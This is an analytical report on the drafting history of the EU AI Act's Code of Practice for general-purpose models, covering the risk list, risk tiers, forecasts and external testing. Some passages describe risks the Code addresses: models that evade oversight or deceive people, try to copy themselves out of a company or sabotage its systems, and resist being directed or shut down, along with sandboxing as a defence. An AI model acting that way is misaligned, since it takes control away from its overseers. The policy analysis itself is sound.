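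Industry was also divided. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that the chosen categories would draw effort away from risks with better recent evidence. It still criticised the mandatory list in its comments on the third draft. Hugging Face was invited to the provider workshops, so the chairs probably heard providers criticise the list for different reasons.

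The chairs explained the removal by saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other risks were serious but better addressed through other laws. They did not mention company requests. In the same note, they credited stakeholder feedback for a much smaller change, the return of the label "loss of control". They may have left out an influence that was awkward to admit, or the legal argument may have mattered more to them here than feedback.

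The second draft offers some support for the legal explanation. It was the first version to set out the criteria the chairs had used to choose risks, and a careful reader in January 2025 could have seen, without Google's input, that discrimination fitted them badly. One criterion was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but the entry on discrimination described risks from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. The entry on manipulation did refer to high-impact capabilities. Other criteria were that harm happens fast, is hard to reverse or can come from a few people, whereas discrimination by automated systems is more often slow and spread out.

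The chairs also kept to their reading after the drafting ended. In a July 2025 statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the final text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They mainly wanted to keep the number of companies in scope at about 5 to 15, not to defend the removal of discrimination. But they no longer had a draft to negotiate, which makes it more likely that they believed what they said.

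Google and Microsoft could therefore have caused the removal, but probably did not. The timing of their requests fits that explanation, but the chairs had a reason of their own. The chairs may also have found that reason more convincing because companies kept repeating it, and the published record does not contain enough evidence to separate the companies' influence from the chairs' own judgment.

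### The chairs' reasons and the replies

The chairs published an online explainer with the third draft. *Civil society’s urgent warning* quotes the explainer and answers three arguments for the change. It is a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, with 16 signatories, including the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe and The Future Society.

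One reason the explainer gave was that the chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". But according to the letter, all but one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

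This reply is persuasive because companies wrote those frameworks voluntarily, before the Act's duties applied to them, and mostly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control in mind. If the Code's list follows what companies already do, the law cannot require more of them. The Code has good reason to copy the frameworks' format, but existing practice is a poor guide to which risks it should cover.

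Another argument was that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished systems than in models, so the companies that build those systems should deal with it. The third draft made a related point by referring to the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The argument for taking these risks off the mandatory list has some merit. The same model can write poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and only the second use can affect whether someone gets a job. The company that builds the ranking tool knows who the applicants are and what the employer does with the scores. The Act also has separate rules on high-risk systems for sensitive uses such as hiring.

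But a downstream company often cannot see the training data or retrain the model, so it may be unable to remove a bias it finds. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, which regulators check for safety without certifying each car built around them. The joint letter pointed out that the Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, even when others also have duties. It also cited a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as evidence that companies can look for such risks in the model itself.

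CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed that existing digital laws would cover the risks removed from the mandatory list. Its doubts are reasonable for most of the laws on the chairs' list. The GDPR deals with personal data, the Digital Services Act with online intermediaries, and the Digital Markets Act mainly with competition from the largest platforms. None of them requires a model developer to test for discrimination before release.

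The argument about systems applies equally to cyber offence and manipulation, which also depend on how people use a model but stayed on the list. All four texts tell providers to take foreseeable systems into account when they assess a model's risks. The chairs needed another reason to treat discrimination differently, and they used the definition of systemic risk.

### Does the Act exclude discrimination?

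Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and, as a separate condition, have an impact on the EU market. The article mentions fundamental rights only in the market condition, as one of the things a risk may harm.

Several of the Act's negotiators supported the critics. The news service MLex reported on 25 March 2025 that they had written to Virkkunen. The joint letter describes them as representatives of the co-legislators, including the Spanish presidency of the Council, Parliament's lead negotiator (the rapporteur) and the negotiators for other political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members of the European Parliament who expressed "great concern". The joint letter quotes the negotiators as tying the significance of systemic risks either to reach or to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and interprets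 this to mean that the definition needed no further narrowing.

The quoted words come from the condition about market impact, so they cannot show that the condition about capabilities is irrelevant. The negotiators know what they meant to agree, but a letter written a year after the Act was finished cannot change its text, and courts would give it little weight. The chairs had the better argument on this point. Under the Act, a serious harm to fundamental rights is a systemic risk only if it is also specific to high-impact capabilities.

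The meaning of "specific to" is harder to settle. On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if weaker models do not pose it, which would exclude discrimination because small and old models discriminate too. The joint letter unintentionally supports this reading when it quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired, as saying that biased outputs and abusive sexual images are already "well established" harms, which suggests that older models cause them too.

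On a looser reading, a risk qualifies if the most capable models pose it in a distinct or more serious form. The mandatory list seems to make sense only on this reading, because people used weaker models and ordinary software for scams, propaganda and cyberattacks long before 2025. The chairs kept cyber offence and manipulation by describing only their large-scale or sophisticated forms, and they could have written a similar entry for discrimination.

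Some evidence also supported such an entry. CDT cited research that found prejudice against speakers of an American dialect grew as models became larger, even though the larger models understood the dialect better. This finding suggests that some bias increases with capability and is harder to notice. It does not show that the bias appears only in the most advanced models, so it supports the looser reading but would not satisfy the strict one.

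The recitals can be used to argue for either including or excluding discrimination. Recital 110 lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among the risks that international approaches have drawn attention to, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyber capabilities and loss of control. The first draft's entry on discrimination used almost the same words, so the chairs probably took it from there. In the final text, they cite recital 110 as a basis for the four specified risks, which means they kept some of its examples and left out others.

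Recital 111 supports the chairs' position more, since it describes systemic risks as those that "result from particularly high capabilities". But under the same sentence, a model can also count as posing systemic risk because of its reach. The joint letter's argument relied on that wording and on Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities.

These provisions decide which models are in scope, not which risks a company must assess, so they do not settle the matter, but they do create a problem for the strict reading. If the Commission designated a model for its impact alone, the model might have no high-impact capabilities for a risk to be specific to. Its provider could then argue that it had no systemic risks to assess, which would make the designation pointless.

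Two of the critics' other legal points are weaker. The joint letter cites recital 101 on the special responsibility of model providers, but that recital introduces the duties to document models and inform downstream companies. CAIDP argued that making rights risks optional contradicts Article 56(4). Under that paragraph, the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people, but it does not specify which risks the code must list.

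The Act's text allowed the chairs either to keep discrimination on the mandatory list or to leave it off. The Act does not require the Code to have such a list. The Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks applies whatever the list contains, and it has no exception for risks that other laws also cover.

The definition cannot explain the timing either, because it was the same in November and December 2024, when the chairs included discrimination. Between December and March, the chairs either thought harder about the definition or heard more from people who wanted a narrow reading. One of those people may have been in the AI Office, which had suggested in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines.

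### What the protests changed

The joint letter asked the chairs to include rights risks and sexual abuse imagery "in the list of types of systemic risk". The signatories meant the mandatory list, which was Appendix 1.1 in the third draft, and this main request failed. The final Appendix 1.1 does include fundamental rights as one of five "types of risks", but it is no longer the mandatory list.

They got several smaller changes:

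| Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Rights risks "for potential consideration" | Examples that signatories "will draw upon" |
| Other risks selected if the provider can foresee them | A set process for finding them, which the provider must describe |
| No mention of rights among dangerous capabilities | Capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" |
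| Misalignment with human intent or values | "Disregard for fundamental rights" added as an example |
| Manipulation of behaviour | Manipulation of behaviour or beliefs, with harm to democracy and rights named |

The duty to describe the process is only partly new, because the third draft already required providers to document their selection of risks in the Model Report. The new entry on capabilities may matter more, because it gives the AI Office a basis for arguing that some rights risks come from a model's capabilities and so can pass the test that discrimination had failed.

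The protests as a whole probably caused this hardening. The changes came after the protests and all went in the direction the critics wanted, whereas the best-documented company requests were for a shorter list and lighter duties. The main rival explanation is that the chairs or the AI Office noticed that the third draft's measure and its notes were inconsistent and brought the text closer to the Act. The two explanations overlap, since the protests were largely about that inconsistency.

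Any one of the letters may have influenced the change, but the final text has no explanatory notes, so this can't be documented for any of them. The five types of risk match a heading in the joint letter, but both copy Article 3(65), so the match doesn't show that the letter had an effect. The negotiators probably had more political weight than the civil society groups because the Commission needed Parliament's goodwill, but no published text links the negotiators' letter to a particular change.

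The limited result also fits what the organisers told civil society. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants at the only workshop for civil society learned that "only minor changes" would be possible. The changes to the rights provisions were more than minor, but they did not alter the mandatory list.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out before the process ended. It had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and language models that systematically produce inaccurate information. Other groups considered leaving. One representative told the investigators that by staying, they let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might drop even lower without them.

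Two additions to the final text match the concerns of Reporters Without Borders. The third draft listed a risk to freedom of expression, which the final text expands to "freedom of expression and information". The third draft also listed a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, and the final text adds a tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". The group may have prompted these additions, through its earlier comments or by leaving, but other participants could also have asked for them. Neither addition makes false information a mandatory risk in its own right.

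## How did the rules on loss of control, risk levels and forecasts change?

Loss of control stayed on the mandatory list of risks from the first draft to the final text. The final text also kept the basic procedure for dealing with the listed risks. A provider sets levels of risk in advance, estimates when its models will reach the next level, tests them during development, and holds back any model whose risk it cannot make acceptable.

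The versions differ mainly in how much the Code specified about loss of control, risk levels and forecasts, and how much it left to companies. The chairs added detail and numerical targets in the second draft. They removed most of the numbers in the third, often citing complaints about rigidity and paperwork. In the final text, they brought back one fixed interval.

### Loss of control and automated AI research

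The European Commission's first draft listed the inability to control powerful autonomous models as one risk and the use of models to automate AI research and development as another. Automated research could speed up progress so much that dangerous new models would appear unpredictably. The two risks are connected, because models that do most of the research could improve their successors faster than people can check them. But either risk could arise without the other. For example, a model that stays under human control could still speed up research dangerously.

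The second draft merged loss of control and automated research into one risk, "loss of human oversight". It described this risk more fully, as a threat to public safety or a route to other systemic risks, and gave examples such as models that evade oversight or deceive people. Automated research became one of the capabilities that could contribute to the risk.

The second draft required companies to define an unacceptable level for each identified risk, so two separate entries would have required two such levels. Because the merger left only one entry, a company could define its only unacceptable level as a model that resists shutdown and never set one for automated research.

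The chairs did not explain the merger, but it was probably a matter of classification. They said they had clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. Automating research is a capability, and in the same draft they added it to the list of capabilities that providers had to consider. The third draft restored the name "loss of control" but not the separate entry for automating research.

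Automated research also appeared in a new place in the European Commission's third draft. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met the threshold for systemic risk, a provider would have had to send an assessment of whether its Framework was adequate for that model. The assessment had to cover risks that could arise during development, before any customer had access. The draft gave two examples involving research:

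- AI makes the company's researchers five times as productive
- a model does the work of a capability research team at a top AI company for a similar total cost

If significant risks arose during development, the provider had to update the assessment at later milestones, but only if something material had changed and 12 weeks had passed since the last one. The update had to focus on how much research labour the provider had automated and what safeguards it had.

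This was the most concrete treatment of automated research in any version. The chairs said they expected to streamline that part further, and the final text has neither the model-specific assessment nor the fivefold example. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists a model autonomously creating or improving AI systems as one possible cause. That covers a model that runs its own research programme, but it's less clear that it covers a company whose human researchers work five times faster with AI help.

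### Risk tiers and the unacceptable level

A risk tier is a threshold that a company sets before it knows how its next model will perform. The company decides what evidence would place a model in the tier and what protections that model would need. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has reasons to play down worrying test results.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
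|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | "Intolerable" | "Unacceptable" | "Unacceptable" | No named level, but the risk must be acceptable |
| Tiers apply to | Dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Every identified risk | Risks on the mandatory list | Risks on the mandatory list |
| Same scale for all companies | Open question | Where possible | No | No |
| Tiers must be measurable | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

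The first draft called the risk levels "tiers of severity", and the chairs asked readers whether that was the right term. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a scale of severity alone would leave out probability. The second draft renamed them "risk tiers" and allowed companies to define them by capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm. It also replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", but this mattered less because both drafts let a company use safeguards to bring the risk back down.

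Dropping the common scale for risk tiers was a bigger loss. The European Commission's second draft called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, which would have let the AI Office see whether one company accepted a risk that another considered unacceptable. The chairs removed this in the third draft because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The two provisions did conflict, since a tier based on hacking ability is hard to compare with one based on expected financial losses. But the chairs could have limited that freedom instead.

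The third draft also required the tiers to be measurable, and the company had to explain how each one related to a harmful outcome. It also had to describe how it would recognise an unacceptable risk that did not match any of its tiers. This would matter if a model proved dangerous in a way nobody had predicted.

The final text bases tiers on capabilities, and companies may add tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. The company no longer has to label a tier unacceptable, but it must explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's final text, the purpose of the Framework is to ensure that the systemic risks from a company's models "are acceptable". Each company still decides which risks are acceptable, so two companies can set different limits for the same risk.

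### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for a model being more dangerous than its test results suggest. Suppose a company sets the threshold for a tier at 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its new model solves 52%. The model may do better with prompts the testers didn't find or tools that users add later. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company would treat the model as if it had already reached the tier.

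Under the first draft, companies had to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities but did not have to include a safety margin. The second draft required a "considerable" margin to cover incomplete testing, later improvements to the model and general uncertainty. In the third draft, the margin had to be "sufficiently wide" and reflect how accurate similar past assessments had been. A company that could not give a number could express the margin in words or set its milestones conservatively. The chairs explained that safety margins were crucial but still a developing practice.

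The third draft also required the Model Report to explain the margin, so the AI Office could challenge it. The final text keeps the margin and says it must account for safeguards failing, for example because someone finds a way around them. The rules on the margin became stricter after the first draft and largely stayed that way, although no version sets a minimum size.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

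Forecasts give a company time to prepare. If protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service takes a year, the company needs to start at least a year before it has a model worth stealing.

The first draft required companies to make best-effort estimates of when they expected to develop a model that would trigger their indicators of systemic risk. The second draft required companies to make an estimate for every tier they had not yet reached, and to include the uncertainty and the intermediate signs they expected to see first. Companies could give ranges or probabilities instead of dates.

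In the third draft, the chairs limited the forecasts to tiers that depend on specific capabilities, in response to feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The distinction is reasonable because a company can plot test scores across several generations of models and extend the line, but the damage a model causes also depends on what criminals, defenders and governments do. The chairs also allowed companies to draw on joint forecasts organised by industry groups. That would save work, but a shared forecast might not show that one company is ahead.

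Other parts of the third draft were stricter. Companies had to state their assumptions and reasons, give numbers where possible, and check their estimates against historical trends. The second draft had only encouraged them to design important tests so that the results could support forecasts, for example by measuring how performance changes with model size. The third draft required them to make their best efforts to use such techniques in the tests most relevant to the highest tiers.

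The final text requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can still use ranges, probabilities and joint forecasts, and must still justify their estimates. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, included a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample framework based mainly on the final text.

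### Checks during training and after release

All four versions of the Code require checks while a model is still being developed, because waiting until it is finished can be dangerous. Someone could steal the model during training, or staff could start using it for sensitive work.

The first two drafts used growth in effective compute as an example of when to check. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The first draft suggested a check at every fourfold increase, and the second at every two- to fourfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, checking at every fourfold increase means three checks, and checking at every doubling means six. Both figures were examples, so the second draft suggested more frequent checks but did not require them.

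The third draft let companies choose milestones based on compute, stages of development or test scores. A company could also schedule a check before giving more people access to the model or connecting it to the internet. The chairs called these alternatives the biggest addition to that part of the draft and said they would keep the Code up to date as the technology changed. The added flexibility is technically well justified because a model can become more dangerous when it gets new tools, even with little further training.

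The third draft also added requirements that companies define their milestones before training began and assess at each one whether the model might reach a risk tier before the next milestone without adequate safeguards. Companies also needed procedures for spotting changes in risk serious enough to justify a pause. The final text keeps a similar system of "trigger points", which a company can base on time, compute, development stages, user access or the model's tools. The tests at these points can be lighter than the full assessment before release.

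#### The six-month cycle

The first draft required companies to revisit their assessment and re-run relevant tests at least every six months after release, or sooner if circumstances changed. The second draft kept this interval and added targets for companies to repeat all the tests relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those for lower tiers.

The second draft also required companies to review their Frameworks more often. The first draft had required an annual review of whether the Framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The second required adequacy reviews every six months and a compliance check six months after each release.

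The third draft dropped the six-month cycle. Instead, a company had to update its Model Report when it had reason to believe that a material change had undermined its case for the model's safety. It again had to review its Framework every year, or sooner after a material change. The draft also removed the separate compliance check, though a company still had to state in an updated Model Report whether it had followed its Framework.

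The chairs said that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had objected that the reviews would create too much paperwork without enough benefit, and had strongly preferred reviews triggered by material changes. Providers' influence on this softening is therefore documented, although the chairs named no company. In another note, the chairs said they had dropped the fixed cycle so that the Code would not create unnecessary work.

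Reviews triggered by material changes can work better than scheduled ones if the company watches closely, since a dangerous change might come a week after a scheduled review. But they depend on the company noticing the change and admitting that it matters, while scheduled reviews have to happen even when the company would prefer to avoid them.

The final text brought back part of the fixed schedule, but with less repetition than the second draft required. A company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, which are the most likely to cause new problems. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable replacement will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment. The annual Framework review also stayed.

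The second draft required providers of open-source models to keep monitoring them after retiring them. The chairs removed this duty in the third draft because it seemed hard to carry out and a poor use of resources. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer is unlikely to see all the ways they use it.

### Models used inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months before offering it to customers. During that time the model may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. If it behaves deceptively or someone steals it, harm can begin before release. But many of the Act's duties start when a provider places a model on the EU market, which makes internal use harder to regulate.

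The first draft referred to deployment without distinguishing internal from external use. The second draft explicitly covered both, requiring a company to assess a model and document the results in a Model Report before deploying it "internally or externally".

The third draft removed that checkpoint. Companies had to assess risks during development, but the Model Report was due only when they made the model available on the market. Companies only had to "consider" notifying the AI Office about significant internal use of a model they did not plan to sell in the EU. The chairs said they had clarified that companies did not have to notify the AI Office about such models.

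The same draft added security rules that treated the model itself as a possible insider threat, like a dishonest employee. They covered attempts by the model to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's systems. One suggested defence was a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. The chairs said they had added these rules to account for "rogue internal deployment", and they did not attribute them to feedback.

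The final text keeps the protection against models acting as insiders. It applies the test of acceptable risk to a model's development and use as well as its release. A company therefore cannot ignore a dangerous model just because only its own staff can use it, but it does not have to complete a Model Report before staff start using it.

### Reasons for more or less caution

The first draft made an exception to its rule on stopping. If a model should not go ahead under a company's Framework, the company could still proceed after improving its safeguards or by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. It could have argued that the model's medical or economic benefits justified releasing it despite a risk the company itself had called intolerable.

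The second draft removed this cost-benefit route. A company could resume only after adding safeguards and showing through a new assessment that the risk was acceptable. Two weaker provisions still encouraged companies to consider the benefits of releasing a model and the benefits lost by restricting it. The chairs did not include the removal among the two major changes they listed to the rules on these decisions, so their reason is unknown.

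The third draft dropped benefits from the justification that companies had to give for releasing a model. Companies had to show that the risk was acceptable, with an adequate safety margin. The chairs said they had narrowed the justification in response to feedback about how many factors can affect a release decision. Companies no longer had to explain their commercial reasoning to the AI Office. The change also made the report a clearer test of safety, because companies could not use expected profits or public benefits to make up for gaps in their evidence.

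The second draft added a reference to the precautionary principle, which comes from the environmental part of the EU treaties. The principle supports action against a serious risk before the scientific evidence is complete. In the Code, it means companies should consider where research and adoption are heading, as well as harm that has already happened, when they identify risks. The third draft repeated the reference in almost the same words, and the final text kept it.

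The chairs did not say who, if anyone, had asked for the reference. It appears in the recitals, which guide interpretation but do not create a separate duty, so a company would not break the Code merely by being less cautious than the principle suggests. But the AI Office could cite the principle when a company argues that a risk is too speculative to assess.

#### Models similar to safe ones

All four versions also let companies do less work for some models. Without such a rule, a company might have to repeat expensive tests for a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. But a company could also misuse the rule to skip tests by calling a model "similar" when it differs in an important way.

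The first draft said extensive measures were less necessary if a new model was likely to have the same capabilities as models already deployed safely. The second draft counted models as similar only if their design, training, capabilities, safeguards and use matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. It did not say how a company would establish what most researchers thought, though a company in doubt could ask the AI Office.

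The third draft replaced this with a category of "safely derived models". A derived model had to come directly from a model that had passed the Code's process, for example through compression or further training. It could not score higher than the original on tests of general capability, beyond a negligible margin of error, and the company must not have weakened its safeguards or made changes likely to add dangerous abilities. If a model met these conditions, the company could reuse earlier test results. The chairs warned that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

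The final text uses the category of "similarly safe or safer models", which no longer requires one model to come from the other. The third draft had used a similar test, but only to decide when a model needed external assessment. The new category is broader than the one the chairs had carefully limited, so the change softens the rules. A recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies the same principle to methods. Companies will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

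### Why the performance indicators disappeared

The second draft contained dozens of KPIs, including 16 for the commitment on collecting evidence about risks. Some examples show what the chairs had in mind:

| What the KPI measured | Target |
|---|---|
| Identified risks with an unacceptable tier | 100% |
| Unreached tiers with a forecast | 100% |
| Tests for the highest tier that are state of the art | 80% |
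| Engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests for the highest tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% |
| Tests that allow some forecasting | 10% |

The KPIs would have given the AI Office simple figures to compare, but many measured effort or quantity instead of safety. A company could meet a target for state-of-the-art tests by adding easy ones it did not need. The section also seemed rushed, since one KPI on protecting model weights appeared twice under different measures.

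In the third draft, the chairs removed all the KPIs. In six of their notes on risk analysis, they wrote that KPIs were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. They also wrote that counting engineering hours did not suit the way many companies were organised and would not be enough to ensure good testing. In the note on company responsibilities, they said some stakeholders had wrongly read the KPIs as compulsory.

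Another note said the KPIs on sharing tools might have created "perverse incentives", which had also been Google's objection. The match adds little evidence of Google's influence, because the phrase is common in discussions of targets and the second draft had already said that KPIs should be hard to circumvent.

The removal softened the rules, but the chairs replaced some targets with standards that are harder to game. Test results reported to the AI Office had to meet the quality expected at a major machine learning conference or leading scientific journal. Testing teams needed relevant qualifications, and the draft gave 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. Officials can't check these standards as quickly as a percentage, but the standards are a better measure of test quality.

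### A model that reaches its unacceptable tier

Suppose a provider uses an example from the third draft to set its unacceptable tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Tests before release show that the provider's new model can do this, and its existing safeguards are not enough.

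| Version | What the provider must do | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Follow the stopping conditions in its Framework | Better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis |
| Second draft | Stop development and deployment under the conditions in its Framework | Better safeguards and a new assessment showing that the risk is acceptable |
| Third draft | Take "appropriate steps", such as adding safeguards or not releasing the model | A new round of analysis showing that the risk is acceptable |
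| Final text | Not proceed with development, release or use while the risk is unacceptable | Better safeguards and a new round of assessment showing that the risk is acceptable |

The first draft would have required the Framework to say when the provider would withdraw or delete a model already on the market. The second draft dropped deletion but required a process for withdrawing the model and falling back on another. The third draft listed restriction, withdrawal and recall, but also let the provider "otherwise address" the risk. The final text keeps those three measures, where necessary, and also requires the provider to act when it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

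An example in the third draft named a level of security that a company would need before its model reached the risk tier, and noted that such security did not yet exist. A provider that had adopted the example would have had to wait for new technology. Under the first draft, it could have tried to justify going ahead by citing the model's benefits.

No version of the Code requires providers to get the AI Office's permission to continue. Under the first draft, companies had to say when their decisions would need authorisation from outsiders, including governments. After feedback, the chairs clarified in the second draft that companies did not need such authorisation and only had to disclose whether it played a role. The provider therefore makes the first judgment itself. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand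 access to a model or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

A provider might also raise its tier to avoid having to stop. The third draft required it to explain every change to the Framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five working days. The AI Office would therefore see such a change, but the draft did not prohibit it.

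### What safety researchers gained, kept and lost

Compared with the first draft, people who wanted strict rules on severe risks gained safety margins, measurable tiers, protection against models acting as insiders and the end of the cost-benefit exception. They also kept forecasts and checks during training, and loss of control stayed on the mandatory list. They lost the separate entry for automated research. The second draft added a common scale and a checkpoint before internal use, but neither lasted.

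When the chairs softened a rule, they often attributed the change to feedback, and for the six-month reviews they specifically mentioned providers. They rarely credited feedback when they tightened a rule, and they never named a safety organisation in their notes on these provisions. When the European Commission announced the third draft, it said the improvements were based on feedback on the second, but this statement is too general to show who caused any particular change.

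This pattern could mean that companies influenced these rules more than safety organisations did. But the chairs also had more reason to explain a concession to those who asked for it than to justify their own additions. Several chairs had worked on AI safety for years and may not have needed outside advice to add a safety margin. Safety organisations may also have asked for these additions in the confidential surveys.

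The changes between the third draft and the final text are the hardest to attribute, because the chairs published no notes on them. The return of six-monthly updates and the clearer rule against proceeding would have pleased safety organisations. They would also have suited the AI Office, which was about to start supervising the companies. A date or a clear prohibition would be easier for it to enforce than a duty to take "appropriate steps".

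## When must outsiders test a model before release?

Risk tiers and safety margins depend on test results, which usually come from the company that wants to release the model. In an external assessment, people independent of the company test the model or review the evidence. All four versions of the Code required some outside testing before release, but they differed in which models and risks the requirement covered and how easily a company could avoid it. The chairs narrowed the requirement in the second draft and greatly broadened it in the third. The final text kept most of the broader requirement but loosened the exemptions.

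Companies and their critics argued about the provision on outside testing until the end. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement published by the think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called it arguably the most contentious measure in the process.

### The duty in the four texts

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Measure 17 | Commitment 16 | Commitment II.11 | Appendix 3.5 |
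| Outsiders' task | "Sufficient" testing | "Relevant parts" of the risk assessment | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| Risks covered | Not stated | Those where the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | All identified systemic risks | All identified systemic risks |
| Exempt models | None | Models shown to add no risk to those on the EU market | Safely derived, similarly safe or safer models | Similarly safe or safer models |
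| If the company has no assessor | Not stated | It relies on internal tests and explains why | It treats the gap as added uncertainty | It treats the gap as added uncertainty and explains why |

Under the European Commission's first draft, signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers, but did not define "appropriate" or "sufficient". It had no exemptions, but the chairs asked readers when outside testing would be counterproductive or unnecessary, and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the testing industry.

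The European Commission's second draft made the duty conditional. A company needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not provide "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the test required classified material. The company judged its own evidence, and it could compare its model with a competitor's even if it knew little about how that model worked.

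In the European Commission's third draft, companies had to obtain external assessments "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". To use this exemption, a company had to compare its model with one it knew well, such as its own earlier model or a fully open-source one. The exemption applied only if the new model scored no higher on any relevant test and had no additional capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which criticised much of the third draft, welcomed this change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

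The final text moved the duty from a separate commitment to an appendix. It still binds signatories, because Measure 3.2 requires them to evaluate models as the appendix specifies. But it now requires outsiders only for model evaluations, while the third draft also required them for the wider risk assessment. If outside testers find that a model can break into hospital computer systems, the company can estimate on its own how likely criminals are to use it for that and how much harm would follow, and no outsider has to check the estimate.

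The first draft suggested that experts might review a company's Framework and its report on the model, and the second encouraged companies to arrange such reviews. The final text mentions external assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate".

Outside testing also comes late in a model's development. The final text requires it in the full assessment before release, and again if a material change calls for a new assessment that earlier tests do not cover. A company can run the lighter tests during training entirely in-house, even if its staff are already using the model.

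### The case against a mandatory test

The chairs recorded three objections from providers to the first draft: there were too few capable assessors, the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and the testing requirement could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". If a company cannot release a model until an outsider has tested it, a slow or hostile tester can delay the release and so has something close to a veto.

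To address the fear that outside assessors could veto a release, the chairs made clear in the second draft that the Model Report was due only at deployment and that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded their disagreement. After further complaints that the second draft had named the AI Office as a possible assessor, the chairs explained in the third that companies could choose any qualified assessor. Under the final text, the company must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision, but the evaluators cannot block a release.

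Another objection concerned the Code's legal basis. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft asked that later drafts avoid significantly expanding on the Act's text or diverging from it. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outsiders. Recital 114 refers to testing models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

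A company can read the recital as leaving the choice to providers. The chairs read it as making external testing appropriate in some cases. They cited it when they limited the duty in December, and again in March to support a much broader duty. The Act therefore allowed a range of answers, and its wording cannot explain why the chairs broadened the duty.

Trade secrets and security were more practical concerns. A tester who can inspect a model's weights may find dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Microsoft argued that the second draft's demands for time, computing power, engineering help and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. This is a good argument for controlling access carefully,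 but a weaker one against outside testing itself, since the companies already allowed some.

### The case for one

Soder and Oueslati compared internal testing to writing and grading your own exam. The comparison suits AI models well because testers choose the tasks, the prompts and how long to keep trying. A tester who stops early may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. A company with a launch date has a reason to stop early, even if nobody there intends to mislead.

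They also cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that profit distorts internal checks. But outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years. These two cases show that outsiders can also fail when the company chooses and pays them, so they are better evidence for strict independence rules than for outside testing in general.

They also argued that EU law already requires outside checks for medical devices, some machinery and the largest online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the platforms to have an annual independent audit, even though the industry for such audits was also young when the duty began. The comparison weakens the companies' argument that assessors are in short supply. It gives less support to the legal argument, because lawmakers wrote the platforms' audit duty into the Digital Services Act itself, while the AI Act has only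 a phrase in a recital.

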